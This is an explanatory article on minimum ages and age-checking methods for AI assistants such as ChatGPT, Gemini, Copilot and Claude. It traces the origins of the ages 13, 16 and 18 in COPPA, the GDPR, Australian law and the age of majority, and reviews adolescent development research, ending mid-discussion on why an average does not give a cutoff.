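# Age Thresholds and Age Assurance for General-Purpose AI Assistants

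## What are age limits and age checks on AI assistants?

A general-purpose AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions and carries out tasks on almost any subject. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. People use the same product to revise for a chemistry test, fix a spreadsheet or talk through a bad week. Their makers set a minimum age, usually 13 but 18 for Claude, and those that allow teenagers give them extra protections. Lawmakers have begun to set their own age limits and to require some check that users are as old as they claim.

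### Assistants and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a product that offers a continuing social or emotional relationship. On Character.AI, for example, users talk with invented characters and return to them as they might to a friend. Companies sell assistants for getting things done. The two kinds of product differ more in their marketing than in their software, because an assistant's language model can also keep up a warm conversation for months if a user wants one.

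Some assistants include companion features. Microsoft's guidance for young Copilot users lists "AI companions", image generation and voice mode among the features a parent can control. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic text chats in ChatGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company's wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan, and OpenAI later postponed it indefinitely.

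A statute that defines a companion chatbot by its maker's purpose excludes ChatGPT. If it instead defines one by what the software can do, such as sustain a relationship over many conversations, it can cover ChatGPT and every other assistant unless the text exempts them.

Providers have also tried to make their assistants act less like companions with minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the version for under-18s should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that the model should also not call itself a friend. These instructions change how the assistant behaves with users the company identifies as minors, but they don't remove the capability, so the product may still meet a definition based on capability.

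### Which age, and how anyone knows it

An age rule combines two decisions. The first is the age threshold, the age at which the rule changes what a person may use or what protections apply. The second is age assurance, the general term for how the provider establishes a user's age.

A provider can keep the same age limit but change how it checks users' ages, as Anthropic has done with Claude. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the limit at 18, or higher where local law requires it. For years, providers could rely on users to be honest about their age when opening an account. Now, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and share the result with app developers, and the Claude mobile app blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18. An age signal is a message of this kind, in which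 an operating system or app store sends an app the user's age range.

The choice of age threshold and the choice of age check can go wrong independently. A sensible threshold achieves little if a ten-year-old can get past it by typing a false birth year, and a rigorous passport check will still enforce a badly chosen threshold. The two choices are connected in one respect, because the effect of a mistaken check depends on what the threshold controls. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in its teen version loses some content and features, while an adult whom Claude wrongly takes for a minor loses the whole service.

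Many rules also apply only to people with accounts. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, which leaves no birth date on file. Google likewise applies its added content filters to minors signed in to a Google account.

### Ways of establishing age

*Self-declaration* means that the user states an age or birth date and nobody checks it, as on a brewery's website that asks visitors for their year of birth. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) does not count self-declaration as age assurance because it enforces nothing. In wider use, "age assurance" covers everything from asking users their age to inspecting their documents.

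*Age verification* establishes age from an authoritative record, such as a passport shown at the door of a bar. Online, the user typically photographs the document and often adds a selfie or short video to show that its owner is present. An organisation that already has the user's date of birth on record can also verify their age. For example, the user logs in to their bank, which looks up the date of birth and passes the age on.

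*Age estimation* means judging a person's age from physical characteristics, usually the face or voice. A shop assistant does this by eye when deciding whether to ask a customer buying wine for identification. Software does it by comparing a new image or recording with patterns it has learned from many others.

*Age inference* means judging a person's age from their behaviour. For example, a neighbour who sees someone leave at eight each morning with a school bag and return at four will conclude that they are school-aged without seeing a birth certificate. Online, the evidence includes what a user writes about and when the account is active.

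*Parental consent* lets a parent decide whether a child gets access. Lueks and colleagues distinguish parental control, where the parent sets the rule in advance, from consent in the narrow sense, where the parent approves after the child has tried to get in. In both cases, the provider relies on the person who gives permission actually being the child's parent.

Services combine these methods. OpenAI asks users for their birth date (self-declaration), then runs software that predicts from account activity whether they are under 18 (inference). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult mistakenly placed in the teen version can regain the ordinary one by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that checks ages (verification).

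### Two kinds of error

An age check's miss rate is the share of minors it treats as adults, and its false-flag rate is the share of adults it treats as minors.

Suppose a service has 100 users, 20 of them minors and 80 adults, and its age check has a miss rate of 10% and a false-flag rate of 10%. The check passes 2 minors as adults and flags 8 adults as minors, so the restricted version has 26 users, 18 minors and 8 adults. Although the two error rates are equal, the check misclassifies four times as many adults as minors because the service has four times as many adults.

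If the group instead has 10 minors and 90 adults, the same check misses 1 minor and flags 9 adults, so half of the 18 people in the restricted version are adults. The check is still right about 90 users in 100, but so is a system that treats everyone as an adult and misses all 10 minors. A single accuracy figure is therefore nearly useless for judging an age check, and a provider that publishes only the miss rate or only the false-flag rate leaves out half of the information needed.

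Most age checks based on estimation or inference have a cut-off that the provider can move. Raising it lets fewer minors through but stops more adults. Providers commonly use a buffer, a margin above the legal age. With a buffer up to 25, anyone the software judges to be under 25 must give further proof of being at least 18, so many 22-year-olds have to show a document such as a passport.

The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT's age check "at times" mistook about 12% of teenagers for adults, according to The Decoder. That would be three teenagers in a class of 25.

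### What four providers require

The rules below come from the providers' own pages. Google's and Microsoft's carry no date.

| Assistant | Minimum age | Treatment of minors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | A separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, for users who state an age of 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. Added safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content; break reminders; optional parental controls | OpenAI, 18 August 2026 |
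| Gemini | 13, or the age that applies in the user's country. Younger children may use it only if a parent enables it in the Family Link app | Added content filters, including filters against claiming to be a person or to have emotions. No access for supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | Google, undated |
| Copilot | 13, higher in some countries | No personalisation, no personalised advertising and no training of AI models on minors' chats. Parents can block the app, limit hours or choose features | Microsoft, undated |
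| Claude | 18, or higher where local law requires | No access | Anthropic, terms effective 8 October 2025 |

A 15-year-old in the United States may therefore use three of these four products, with different protections in each. OpenAI's protections mostly cover what the assistant will discuss and how it presents itself, while several of Microsoft's cover what happens to the data. OpenAI shows no ads in accounts that it places in the teen version, whereas Microsoft may show minors ads based on what they are currently asking about.

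Gemini's supervised accounts are the exception to the usual minimum age of 13. Google emails the parent when the child first activates the app and lets the parent switch it off at any time. It also tells parents that Gemini's filters are imperfect and that children should not treat Gemini as a friend or discuss personal problems with it.

### How many minors use assistants, and for what

In the newest national survey in the United States, the advocacy group Common Sense Media asked 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about their free time. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, summarised the results in October in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Overall, 65% had used an AI chatbot or companion. The share rose from 36% at age 9 to 55% at age 11 and 73% by age 13.

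The institute concluded that age gating does not appear to work in the general population. That is a fair reading of the totals, although not every child under 13 counted in them broke a rule, since Gemini admits younger children with a parent's permission. Some teenagers also use Claude despite its minimum age of 18. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports Pew Research Center figures showing that 3% of US teenagers had used Claude, compared with 59% for ChatGPT, 23% for Gemini, 20% for Meta AI, 14% for Copilot and 9% for Character.AI.

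In an earlier Common Sense Media survey, from March 2026, 58% of the youngest group, children aged 9 to 12, had used AI chatbots, compared with a little under half in the October survey. The March survey covered use in general, including schoolwork, while the October survey covered use in free time, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

Pew has the most careful data on how teenagers use chatbots. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots. Of all the teenagers, 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, which is a difficulty for any scheme that relies on parents knowing about that use.

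Estimates of emotional use vary widely between surveys. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all children surveyed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the JED Foundation, a mental health group that surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 in schools. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Some of the difference may be real growth since autumn 2025, but more of it probably comes from differences in the questions. For example, asking a chatbot whether a bad test will ruin one's grades counts as use under stress, but few teenagers would call it emotional support.

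Overall use was lower in the United Kingdom. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, found that 56% of those aged 8 to 17 used AI, as did 66% of those aged 16 and 17. About 11% of the full 8-to-17 group had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

The Wall Street Journal reports that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, the largest published figure for a single product. OpenAI has no register of its users' ages, so the figure is presumably based on stated and predicted ages and includes their errors. If the 12% miss rate applied to the whole group, ChatGPT would be treating about 12 million minors as adults.

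Most of this use seems to be light. According to OpenAI, teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The October survey found an average of about an hour among young people who had used AI the day before. The figures are compatible because the survey's average covers every AI chatbot and excludes anyone who had not used one that day. OpenAI's average also leaves out teenagers it has not identified as teenagers.

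## Where did the ages 13, 16 and 18 come from?

The minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot goes back to a U.S. privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The law defined a child as anyone under 13 and required commercial websites to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information, such as a full name, home address or phone number.

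COPPA regulates the collection of children's personal information, not what children may see. Under COPPA, a website can show a nine-year-old anything as long as it collects no personal information, and with a parent's consent it can collect that too. Its drafters were deciding when a marketer must ask a parent before recording a child's address, which is a different question from when a child can safely use a general-purpose AI assistant.

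### Why Congress chose 13

In March 1998, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, looked at 212 children's websites. They found that 89% collected personal information, 23% told children to ask a parent first, and three sites required a parent's consent beforehand. One site asked children whether anyone had given them stocks or savings bonds, and posted the full names and ages of its contest winners.

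*Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported these findings to Congress that June and recommended a law with two tiers. For children aged 12 and under, a site would need a parent's prior consent if the information could let someone contact the child offline, or if the site meant to publish it or pass it on. For children over 12, the site would only have to notify the parents and let them have the information removed.

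The FTC justified dividing children at that point in one sentence, which said that Congress and the industry's own regulators had traditionally treated children of 12 and under as "particularly vulnerable to overreaching by marketers". The age limit in these earlier protections varied. The advertising industry's guidelines for children and a 1992 federal law against advertising pay-per-call phone numbers to children both covered only those under 12, so they left out the 12-year-olds whom the FTC wanted to include. A closer match was the federal cap, from 1991, on advertising in television programmes made for children of 12 and younger.

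Lee Peeler, a former FTC official who helped craft COPPA, gave a similar account in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (Jargon, 2022). He said regulators had used "under 12" as a rule of thumb since the 1970s, and that research supported it by showing that children aged 8 to 12 could tell advertising from other content. This research is the nearest thing to developmental evidence in the history of the age-13 threshold, but if it supports any threshold, it is one nearer 8 than 13. A child who can tell a cereal advert from a cartoon may also still not know whether to give a website their address.

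Better evidence may have been available. At an FTC workshop in June 1996, the privacy scholar Alan Westin pointed to a large psychology and sociology literature on children, parents and privacy, and urged regulators to start from it. The 1998 report instead cites two pages of testimony from a later workshop to support its claim that children lack the developmental capacity to consent.

### The missing tier for teenagers

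Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain introduced the first Senate bill, the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998*, on 17 July 1998. It defined a child as anyone under 16 but required parental consent only for those under 13. For older children, it followed the FTC's second tier by requiring websites to make reasonable efforts to tell parents what they were collecting and give them a chance to stop it. That provision covered children "over the age of 12 and under the age of 17", which doesn't match the bill's own definition of a child and suggests hasty drafting.

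The Senate bill that became law set 13 as the age for consent from its first draft, but the Senate dropped the weaker protection for teenagers. In the House, the initial bill from Edward Markey, then a member, defined a child as someone under 16. The popular account that Congress started at 16 and bargained down to 13 is therefore right about Markey's bill but misleading about the Senate's.

According to Jargon, online businesses and civil liberties groups, which seldom agreed, had both objected to covering teenagers. The businesses did not want to lose them as customers. The civil liberties groups feared that teenagers who needed a parent's permission might not look for information about birth control, abortion or escaping abuse. Kathryn Montgomery, whose Center for Media Education had pushed the FTC to investigate children's websites, told Jargon that she thought those concerns were reasonable.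 They also apply when parents are notified but not asked for consent, because the notice itself can reveal what the teenager was looking for.

The official record contains very little about any of this. In a statement of 7 October 1998, printed in the Congressional Record (1998), Bryan explained that the sponsors had revised the bill with marketers, online companies, the FTC, privacy groups and First Amendment organisations. The session was nearly over, so the committee had not had time to file the written report that would normally explain its choices. Bryan's section-by-section summary states that the law covers children under 13, but it gives no reason for choosing that age.

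In a separate debate on harmful content that day, the Senate voted 98 to 1 for an amendment by Senator Dan Coats that withheld a tax benefit from commercial pornography sites unless they kept out people under 17. Later that month, Congress put COPPA into a large spending act, along with a related measure that, according to International Information Programs, restricted commercial material "harmful to minors" to people aged 17 and older. Courts blocked the related measure, and it never took effect. COPPA remained in force, and people came to treat its age for data collection as if it were an age for content.

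### What the drafters and the FTC said later

Markey, by then a senator, told Jargon about the result, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then." He added that it was the best he could do.

The FTC has defended 13, though its account of the original reason changed. Its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, testified on the Senate bill in September 1998. His statement, the FTC's *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), said that "most young children" lack the knowledge or judgment to decide whether to give out personal information. It cited no study for this claim and attached no age to it. Thirteen years later, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2011) described the claim as being about children "under age 13".

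The reasons it gave in 2011 for not raising the age are more persuasive and mostly concern parental consent. The consent procedure starts with the child supplying a parent's contact details. Teenagers are less likely than young children to do that honestly and more likely to lie about their age. Courts have also held that children's constitutional right to find information and express themselves grows as they get older. Teenagers use many of the same sites as adults, so a rule for them could also burden adults' speech.

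The FTC accepted that teenagers "tend to be more impulsive than adults" and may think less clearly about consequences, but it still concluded that they needed different privacy protections rather than their parents' permission. On this argument, the age of 13 reflects roughly when asking for a parent's permission stops working, much more than whether a 13-year-old has good judgment.

Congress has since returned to the teenage tier it dropped. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act ("COPPA 2.0")* (2026), the Senate passed a bill extending the law to teenagers by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026, and a House version followed on 22 June. The Senate bill covers ages 13 to 16 and lets teenagers consent for themselves, which avoids the earlier problem of notifying their parents. According to a speech in the Congressional Record, it would also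 ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers and let them or their parents delete data that companies hold.

### How a consent rule became a minimum age

COPPA doesn't forbid anyone under 13 to use a website. The minimum age came from how companies chose to comply.

The first Senate bill applied to sites that "knowingly" collected information from children, which courts read to include cases where a company should have known. Congress changed this to the stricter standard of actual knowledge, so a general-audience site has duties only once it knows that a user is a child. It does not have to investigate its users' ages, but if it asks and a user answers "11", its duties begin. Sites aimed at children must comply whether or not they know a user's age.

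The cheapest option for most companies was to announce a minimum age of 13 and take users at their word. Jargon notes that if a younger child lies, a general-audience site can legally collect and share that child's data. A company therefore gains nothing by finding out that the child lied.

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center interviewed families and found that most parents took the age limit of 13 for a safety warning and did not know that it concerned privacy. In the center's *COPPA Implemented Is Misinterpreted by Public*, parents defended age limits on social networks by saying that younger children were too immature for them. Some of the same parents had taught their children which birth year to enter. Even specialist lawyers have had to guess why Congress chose 13. Ad Law Access' *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* (2021) speculates that Congress may have been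 thinking of the first year of the teens or the age of a bar mitzvah.

### Europe moves from 13 to 16

The European Union first proposed the American age of 13. In January 2012 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 8 of the proposal required a parent's consent before an online service could process the data of a child under 13. The Commission said in its impact assessment that the age was inspired by COPPA and should not unduly burden companies. It chose 13 for compatibility with the American rule, so the proposal also inherited any weaknesses in that rule's choice of age.

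The European Parliament kept 13 in its version of March 2014. The member states' version of June 2015 named no age and left the matter to national or EU law. The two sides then negotiated the final text in closed meetings. In December 2015, days before they finished, 16 appeared in the draft. Technology companies protested, as did some child-safety organisations, which worried that teenagers would lose access to help or lie about their age. The negotiators kept 16 as the default but allowed each country to go as low as 13.

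They published no developmental evidence for the change. The regulation's preamble says that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, but this is true of children generally, so it doesn't help in choosing between 13 and 16. Countries could set a lower age, and their choices varied. When the regulation took effect in 2018, the United Kingdom chose 13, Spain soon settled on 14 and France on 15, and Germany stayed at 16. A 15-year-old in Strasbourg could therefore consent alone, while one across the Rhine in Kehl needed a parent's approval.

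Like COPPA, Article 8 governs data and not content, as Lueks and colleagues point out. It applies only where a company relies on the user's consent as its legal ground for processing data, so it is narrower than its nickname, the "age of digital consent", suggests. The GDPR offers other grounds, such as needing the data to perform a contract. Where Article 8 applies, companies must make reasonable efforts to check that the person consenting is old enough or that a parent has agreed. Lueks and colleagues note that this creates a circular problem, still unsolved, because an age-checking service will usually fall under Article 8 itself and so must know the user's age before it can tell whose permission it needs to check it.

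### Australia's age for social media

Australia's age limit of 16 has a different purpose. Its law, passed in November 2024 and in effect since 10 December 2025, requires certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Unlike under COPPA and Article 8, a parent's permission does not create an exception.

The Australian government committed to a minimum age for social media before deciding what it would be. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan in September 2024, the range under discussion was 14 to 16, and he preferred 16. In a review for South Australia, former chief justice Robert French had just proposed banning children under 14 and requiring parental consent at 14 and 15. In November the state and territory leaders agreed with Albanese on 16, although Tasmania would have preferred 14.

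The government gave three main reasons. Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, told Parliament that nearly two-thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had seen seriously harmful material online, such as content about suicide or self-harm. Rowland also wanted to set a social norm that parents could point to when a child insisted everybody else had an account. Finally, the government described early adolescence as a critical stage of development and said three more years without an account would give children time to build friendships offline and become more resilient.

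This gave development a more prominent place than the drafters of COPPA or Article 8 had, but the argument supports a delay better than it supports the exact age. The figure for harmful material covers 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law allows to have accounts, so it can't show that risk falls at 16. The "three more years" start from 13, the age that platforms had taken from COPPA. More than 140 academics and other experts had signed an open letter in October 2024 calling a ban too blunt an instrument. Other governments have not all chosen 16. Lueks and colleagues report a limit of 15 in Greece.

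### Why adulthood begins at 18

Eighteen is the age of majority in most countries, when the law treats a person as an adult who can sign contracts and manage their own affairs. In England and the countries that inherited its law, the age of majority was 21 for centuries. Historians usually trace that figure to the age at which a young man could fight in heavy armour in medieval military service.

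In the 1960s, the British government asked a committee under the judge John Latey whether people under 21 should be able to make binding contracts, deal in property and marry without their parents' consent. The committee reported in 1967 that the historical reasons for choosing 21 no longer applied, that young people were maturing earlier than in the past, and that most were ready for these responsibilities by 18. Two members dissented. Parliament lowered the age of majority to 18 from the start of 1970.

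Maturity was therefore part of the British argument, whereas the record doesn't show that it was part of the argument for COPPA. But the committee was judging whether young people were ready for mortgages and marriage. It relied largely on witnesses' opinions, and it did its work well before brain imaging or most of the experimental research on adolescent decision-making.

In the United States, military service mattered again. The country had drafted men at 18 since 1942, while most states made them wait until 21 to vote, and the Vietnam War made that hard to defend. Supporters of a lower voting age also argued that 18-year-olds were better educated than earlier generations and already had many adult responsibilities. The Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, and most states soon lowered the age of majority too, though it is still 19 in Alabama and Nebraska and 21 in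 Mississippi. Many states had also lowered the drinking age, but after studies linked this to more road deaths, Congress pressed them in 1984 to raise that one age back to 21.

The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gave 18 its international standing. It defines a child as anyone under 18 unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. During the drafting, some delegates thought 18 was too high and suggested 15, which the UN had used for its International Year of the Child, or 14, when compulsory schooling ended in many countries. The drafters kept 18 because they wanted to protect as many young people as possible, and the exception for earlier majority made the number easier to accept. The debate was mainly about different countries' laws and school systems, and developmental research played little visible part.

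The convention gives children special protection until they turn 18, but it gives no general support for keeping everyone under that age away from something. Children have a right under the convention to seek and receive information, and parents should guide them in line with their "evolving capacities", meaning that a child should gain independence gradually.

### How the ages reached AI assistants

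AI companies adopted these ages in their terms of service. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its terms required users to be 18. In March 2023 the company lowered the age to 13 and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. COPPA's consent requirement applies only to children under 13, so the new limit let OpenAI admit most American teenagers without setting up the procedure for verifying parents.

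In some European countries, Gemini and Copilot have higher minimum ages, largely because of Article 8. For example, Google's minimum age for managing one's own account has followed the national choices, at 15 in France and 16 in Germany.

Anthropic's limit of 18 for Claude matches the age of majority. Terms of service are a contract, and minors can usually back out of contracts, which Landesberg and colleagues list among the law's traditional protections for children. A company that accepts only adults avoids that problem and most questions about parental consent.

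The teen version of ChatGPT covers ages 13 to 17 because it fills the gap between the two older thresholds, 13 and 18. The 13 comes from a rule about marketing data, and the 18 from a rule about contracts and votes. Australia's threshold of 16 did not carry over to assistants in the same way because the law as passed covers services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with one another. A conversation with an assistant has only one user.

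## Do these ages match how young people mature?

Nobody chose 13, 16 or 18 by testing young people's judgment, but these ages could still be good thresholds. Psychologists have tested thousands of people aged 10 to 30 on memory, planning and self-control. The average results give some support for 16 for decisions people can make calmly, and for 18 or later for decisions made under pressure. They give no particular support for 13, which falls in the middle of the years of fastest change.

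### Calm reasoning and self-control under pressure

Many psychologists believe that "cold" and "hot" cognition mature on different schedules. Cold cognition is the thinking people do when calm, such as when they compare two phone contracts and can reread the terms, ask somebody and sleep on it. Hot cognition is the thinking they do in heated moments, such as when they are furious at midnight and friends are urging them to send a half-typed message. The same person may choose differently in the two situations.

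The idea became prominent through a legal dispute. In a US abortion case decided in 1990, the American Psychological Association argued that adolescents could decide whether to have an abortion about as well as adults could. Steinberg and Scott later argued in *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* that adolescents make worse decisions than adults, are less able to resist coercion and have characters that are still forming. The association made a similar argument in *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 case that ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, saying that adolescents were too immature to bear full responsibility. Justice Antonin Scalia accused the association of contradicting itself.

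Steinberg, Cauffman and colleagues replied in *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009) that both claims could be true. A pregnant teenager usually has time to think and adults to consult, while teenagers often commit crimes on impulse and in groups. The researchers tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 in five parts of the United States. They measured reasoning with tests of memory and verbal fluency. They measured what they called psychosocial maturity mainly with questionnaires about impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, perception of risk, thinking about the future and standing up to friends.

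Reasoning scores rose until about age 16, then levelled off. Psychosocial maturity differed little between ages 10 and 17, then rose. People aged 16 and 17 scored lower on psychosocial maturity than those aged 22 and over, and even those aged 18 to 21 scored lower than those aged 26 and over.

### The test in eleven countries

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, repeated the comparison with 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. They recruited people in cities through flyers, newspaper ads and word of mouth, and tested them individually for two hours each.

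The reasoning tests again covered memory and verbal fluency. For example, participants repeated strings of digits backwards and named as many words as they could in a minute. The psychosocial measures this time included tasks as well as questionnaires. Participants chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and played a gambling game with good and bad decks of cards. They also solved the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between pegs, while researchers timed how long each person waited before the first move.

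In the combined sample, reasoning rose steeply until about age 16 and then barely changed. Psychosocial maturity rose linearly up to age 30, so these data don't identify an age at which it is complete. Icenogle and colleagues proposed one legal boundary, perhaps at 16, for decisions that time pressure, strong emotion and coercion are unlikely to impair, and another, at 18 or later, for decisions they might impair.

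The pattern for reasoning appeared in every country except Jordan. The pattern for psychosocial maturity varied much more. Maturity levelled off in the 20s in the United States, fell after the mid-20s in Colombia, and showed no relation to age in Jordan or Kenya. In *Coming of Age*, a dissertation on the same data, Icenogle (2018) reported that in some countries self-control reached adult levels no later than reasoning did. Icenogle recommended separate legal ages "at least in the U.S." and called the implications for other countries unclear. The abstract of the published article omits that qualification.

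The eleven-country results also don't directly measure decisions made under emotional or social pressure, because participants were tested alone with a researcher. Gardner and Steinberg's 2005 driving-game experiment came closer to those conditions. Teenagers took more risks when friends were watching, while adults over 24 hardly changed. The eleven-country reasoning tests are also narrow, since someone who can repeat seven digits backwards may still lack the experience to recognise bad advice.

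"Psychosocial maturity" also covers several traits. *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22* (2026) separates it into temperance, responsibility and perspective because each may have its own causes and consequences. A single score would place a teenager who is good at thinking ahead but bad at controlling their temper somewhere in the middle.

### Executive function, and the age of 25

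Executive function means the mental skills that keep a person working towards a goal, such as holding information in mind, suppressing an automatic response, switching between tasks and planning. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 23 measures of these skills and 10,766 people aged 8 to 35.

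Earlier researchers had often assumed a shape for the growth curve, such as a straight line. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues let the data determine the shape, then calculated the slope at every tenth of a year and noted where it differed clearly from zero. Twenty of the 23 measures changed with age and followed much the same curve. Performance improved quickly from 10 to 15, more slowly from 15 to 18, and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. Between 10 and 15, accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

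This seems to conflict with a plateau at 16, partly because the studies define maturity differently. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues treat a skill as mature when they can no longer detect change, and a larger or more precise study might detect change until a later age. They also tested speed and resistance to automatic responses, which the 2019 reasoning tests mostly left out. In both sets of results, most of the growth comes before 16.

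Neither supports 25, the age at which the brain supposedly finishes developing. According to The News International's *When do we really become adults?* (2026), early studies stopped following people at around 20, and 25 was a guess that came to be treated as fact. *The limits of age based restrictions*, from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, says the brain finishes developing "well into most individuals' 20s" but that no precise age of full maturity exists. Brain scans could not settle a legal age anyway because, as *Neurodevelopmental justice* (2026) explains, differences in how mature a brain looks do not translate directly into differences in behaviour.

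### Following the same people as they grow up

Most of this research is cross-sectional, meaning it compares people of different ages at one time. A 25-year-old may outscore a 15-year-old because of age or because they went to different kinds of school. *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing the same 1,093 young people at about ages 10, 14, 17 and 21.

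They used three tasks: the Tower of London, a memory test with letters, and the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, such as blue for the word "red". On average, participants improved on all three between ages 10 and 17. In the places that managed a fourth round of testing, improvement then slowed on the Stroop and memory tasks but not on the Tower of London. The pandemic disrupted that round, so the slowdown is less certain than the earlier improvement, though it matches what Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found.

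The places differed greatly in starting scores and rates of growth, in ways that national wealth would not explain. Kenyan participants improved least on the Stroop task and most on the other two. A lawmaker trying to identify the local age of maturity would get a different answer from each task.

The line between the two kinds of maturity can also be blurry, because researchers can use the Tower of London puzzles to measure either one, depending on how they score them. Folker and colleagues counted how many puzzles a person solved in the fewest moves and used the count to measure executive function. Icenogle and colleagues timed the pause before the first move and used it to measure psychosocial maturity.

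Executive function scores at different ages may not measure quite the same thing. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* (2025) followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18 and found that suppressing responses, switching tasks and updating memory were separate skills from about 11 to 15. After 15, suppressing responses and switching tasks merged into one skill. If that holds elsewhere, a single growth curve from 10 to 18 partly combines measures of different things.

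### Ages at which social media use predicts lower satisfaction

Another reason for an age limit, besides ability, is that the same experience may do more harm at some ages than at others. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, looked for such ages in two British surveys of 84,011 people. Their main analysis followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21.

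Each year, participants rated their life satisfaction on a seven-point scale and said how long they spent interacting with friends on social sites, in five bands from none to seven hours or more. The researchers compared each person's answers with that person's usual level, because teenagers who are always unhappy and always online would otherwise create a link between the two even if neither caused the other.

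Heavier use than usual predicted lower satisfaction a year later for girls at ages 11 to 13, for boys at 14 and 15, and for both at 19. The effects were small. Moving up one band of use predicted a drop of 0.14 points for girls at 12 and 0.18 points for boys at 15. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later, at every age.

Supporters of a limit of 16 cite these results. After Babel's *Why Every Country Should Set 16 (or Higher) as the Minimum Age* points to the boys' window at 14 and 15, which a limit of 13 or 14 would not cover. The World Happiness Report (2026) makes a related biological argument that repeated experiences can have unusually strong effects on the brain during puberty, which most adolescents complete by 15 or 16.

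The window at 19 complicates this argument because the estimate for boys was larger at 19 than at 14, yet nobody proposes banning 19-year-olds. Orben and colleagues suggest that leaving home may explain it, though they could not test that. The windows' edges are also less sharp than they look. For girls, the estimated drop was 0.08 points at 13, which passed the usual test of statistical significance, and 0.07 points at 16, which narrowly failed it. That 0.01-point difference is too small to show that girls are sensitive at 13 but safe at 16.

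Newer evidence has not settled the matter. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* (2024), which used reports that young people made during the day, tentatively supports a sensitive period in early adolescence. But in 2026 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, one of Orben's co-authors, told a parliamentary committee that scientists know "almost nothing" about how social media affects adolescent brains. According to TechRadar's *Brain experts tell the UK government there's very little scientific evidence*, she said the few existing studies were small, unreplicated and purely correlational. She was not retracting the earlier work, because she was speaking about brains rather than life satisfaction, but her testimony weakens any claim that brain science explains the windows.

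Experiments would be more convincing, but there are none on younger teenagers. ScienceBlog reports that Lind and colleagues gathered all 40 randomised experiments on cutting back social media and found no participant under 16, the age group that Australia's law covers. The British surveys asked about interacting with friends, so their results can't be applied directly to conversations with an assistant.

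### Why an average does not give a cutoff

If 18-year-olds score on average 0.4 standard deviations above 15-year-olds on some trait, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, then a randomly chosen 15-year-old will score higher than a randomly chosen 18-year-old about 39% of the time.

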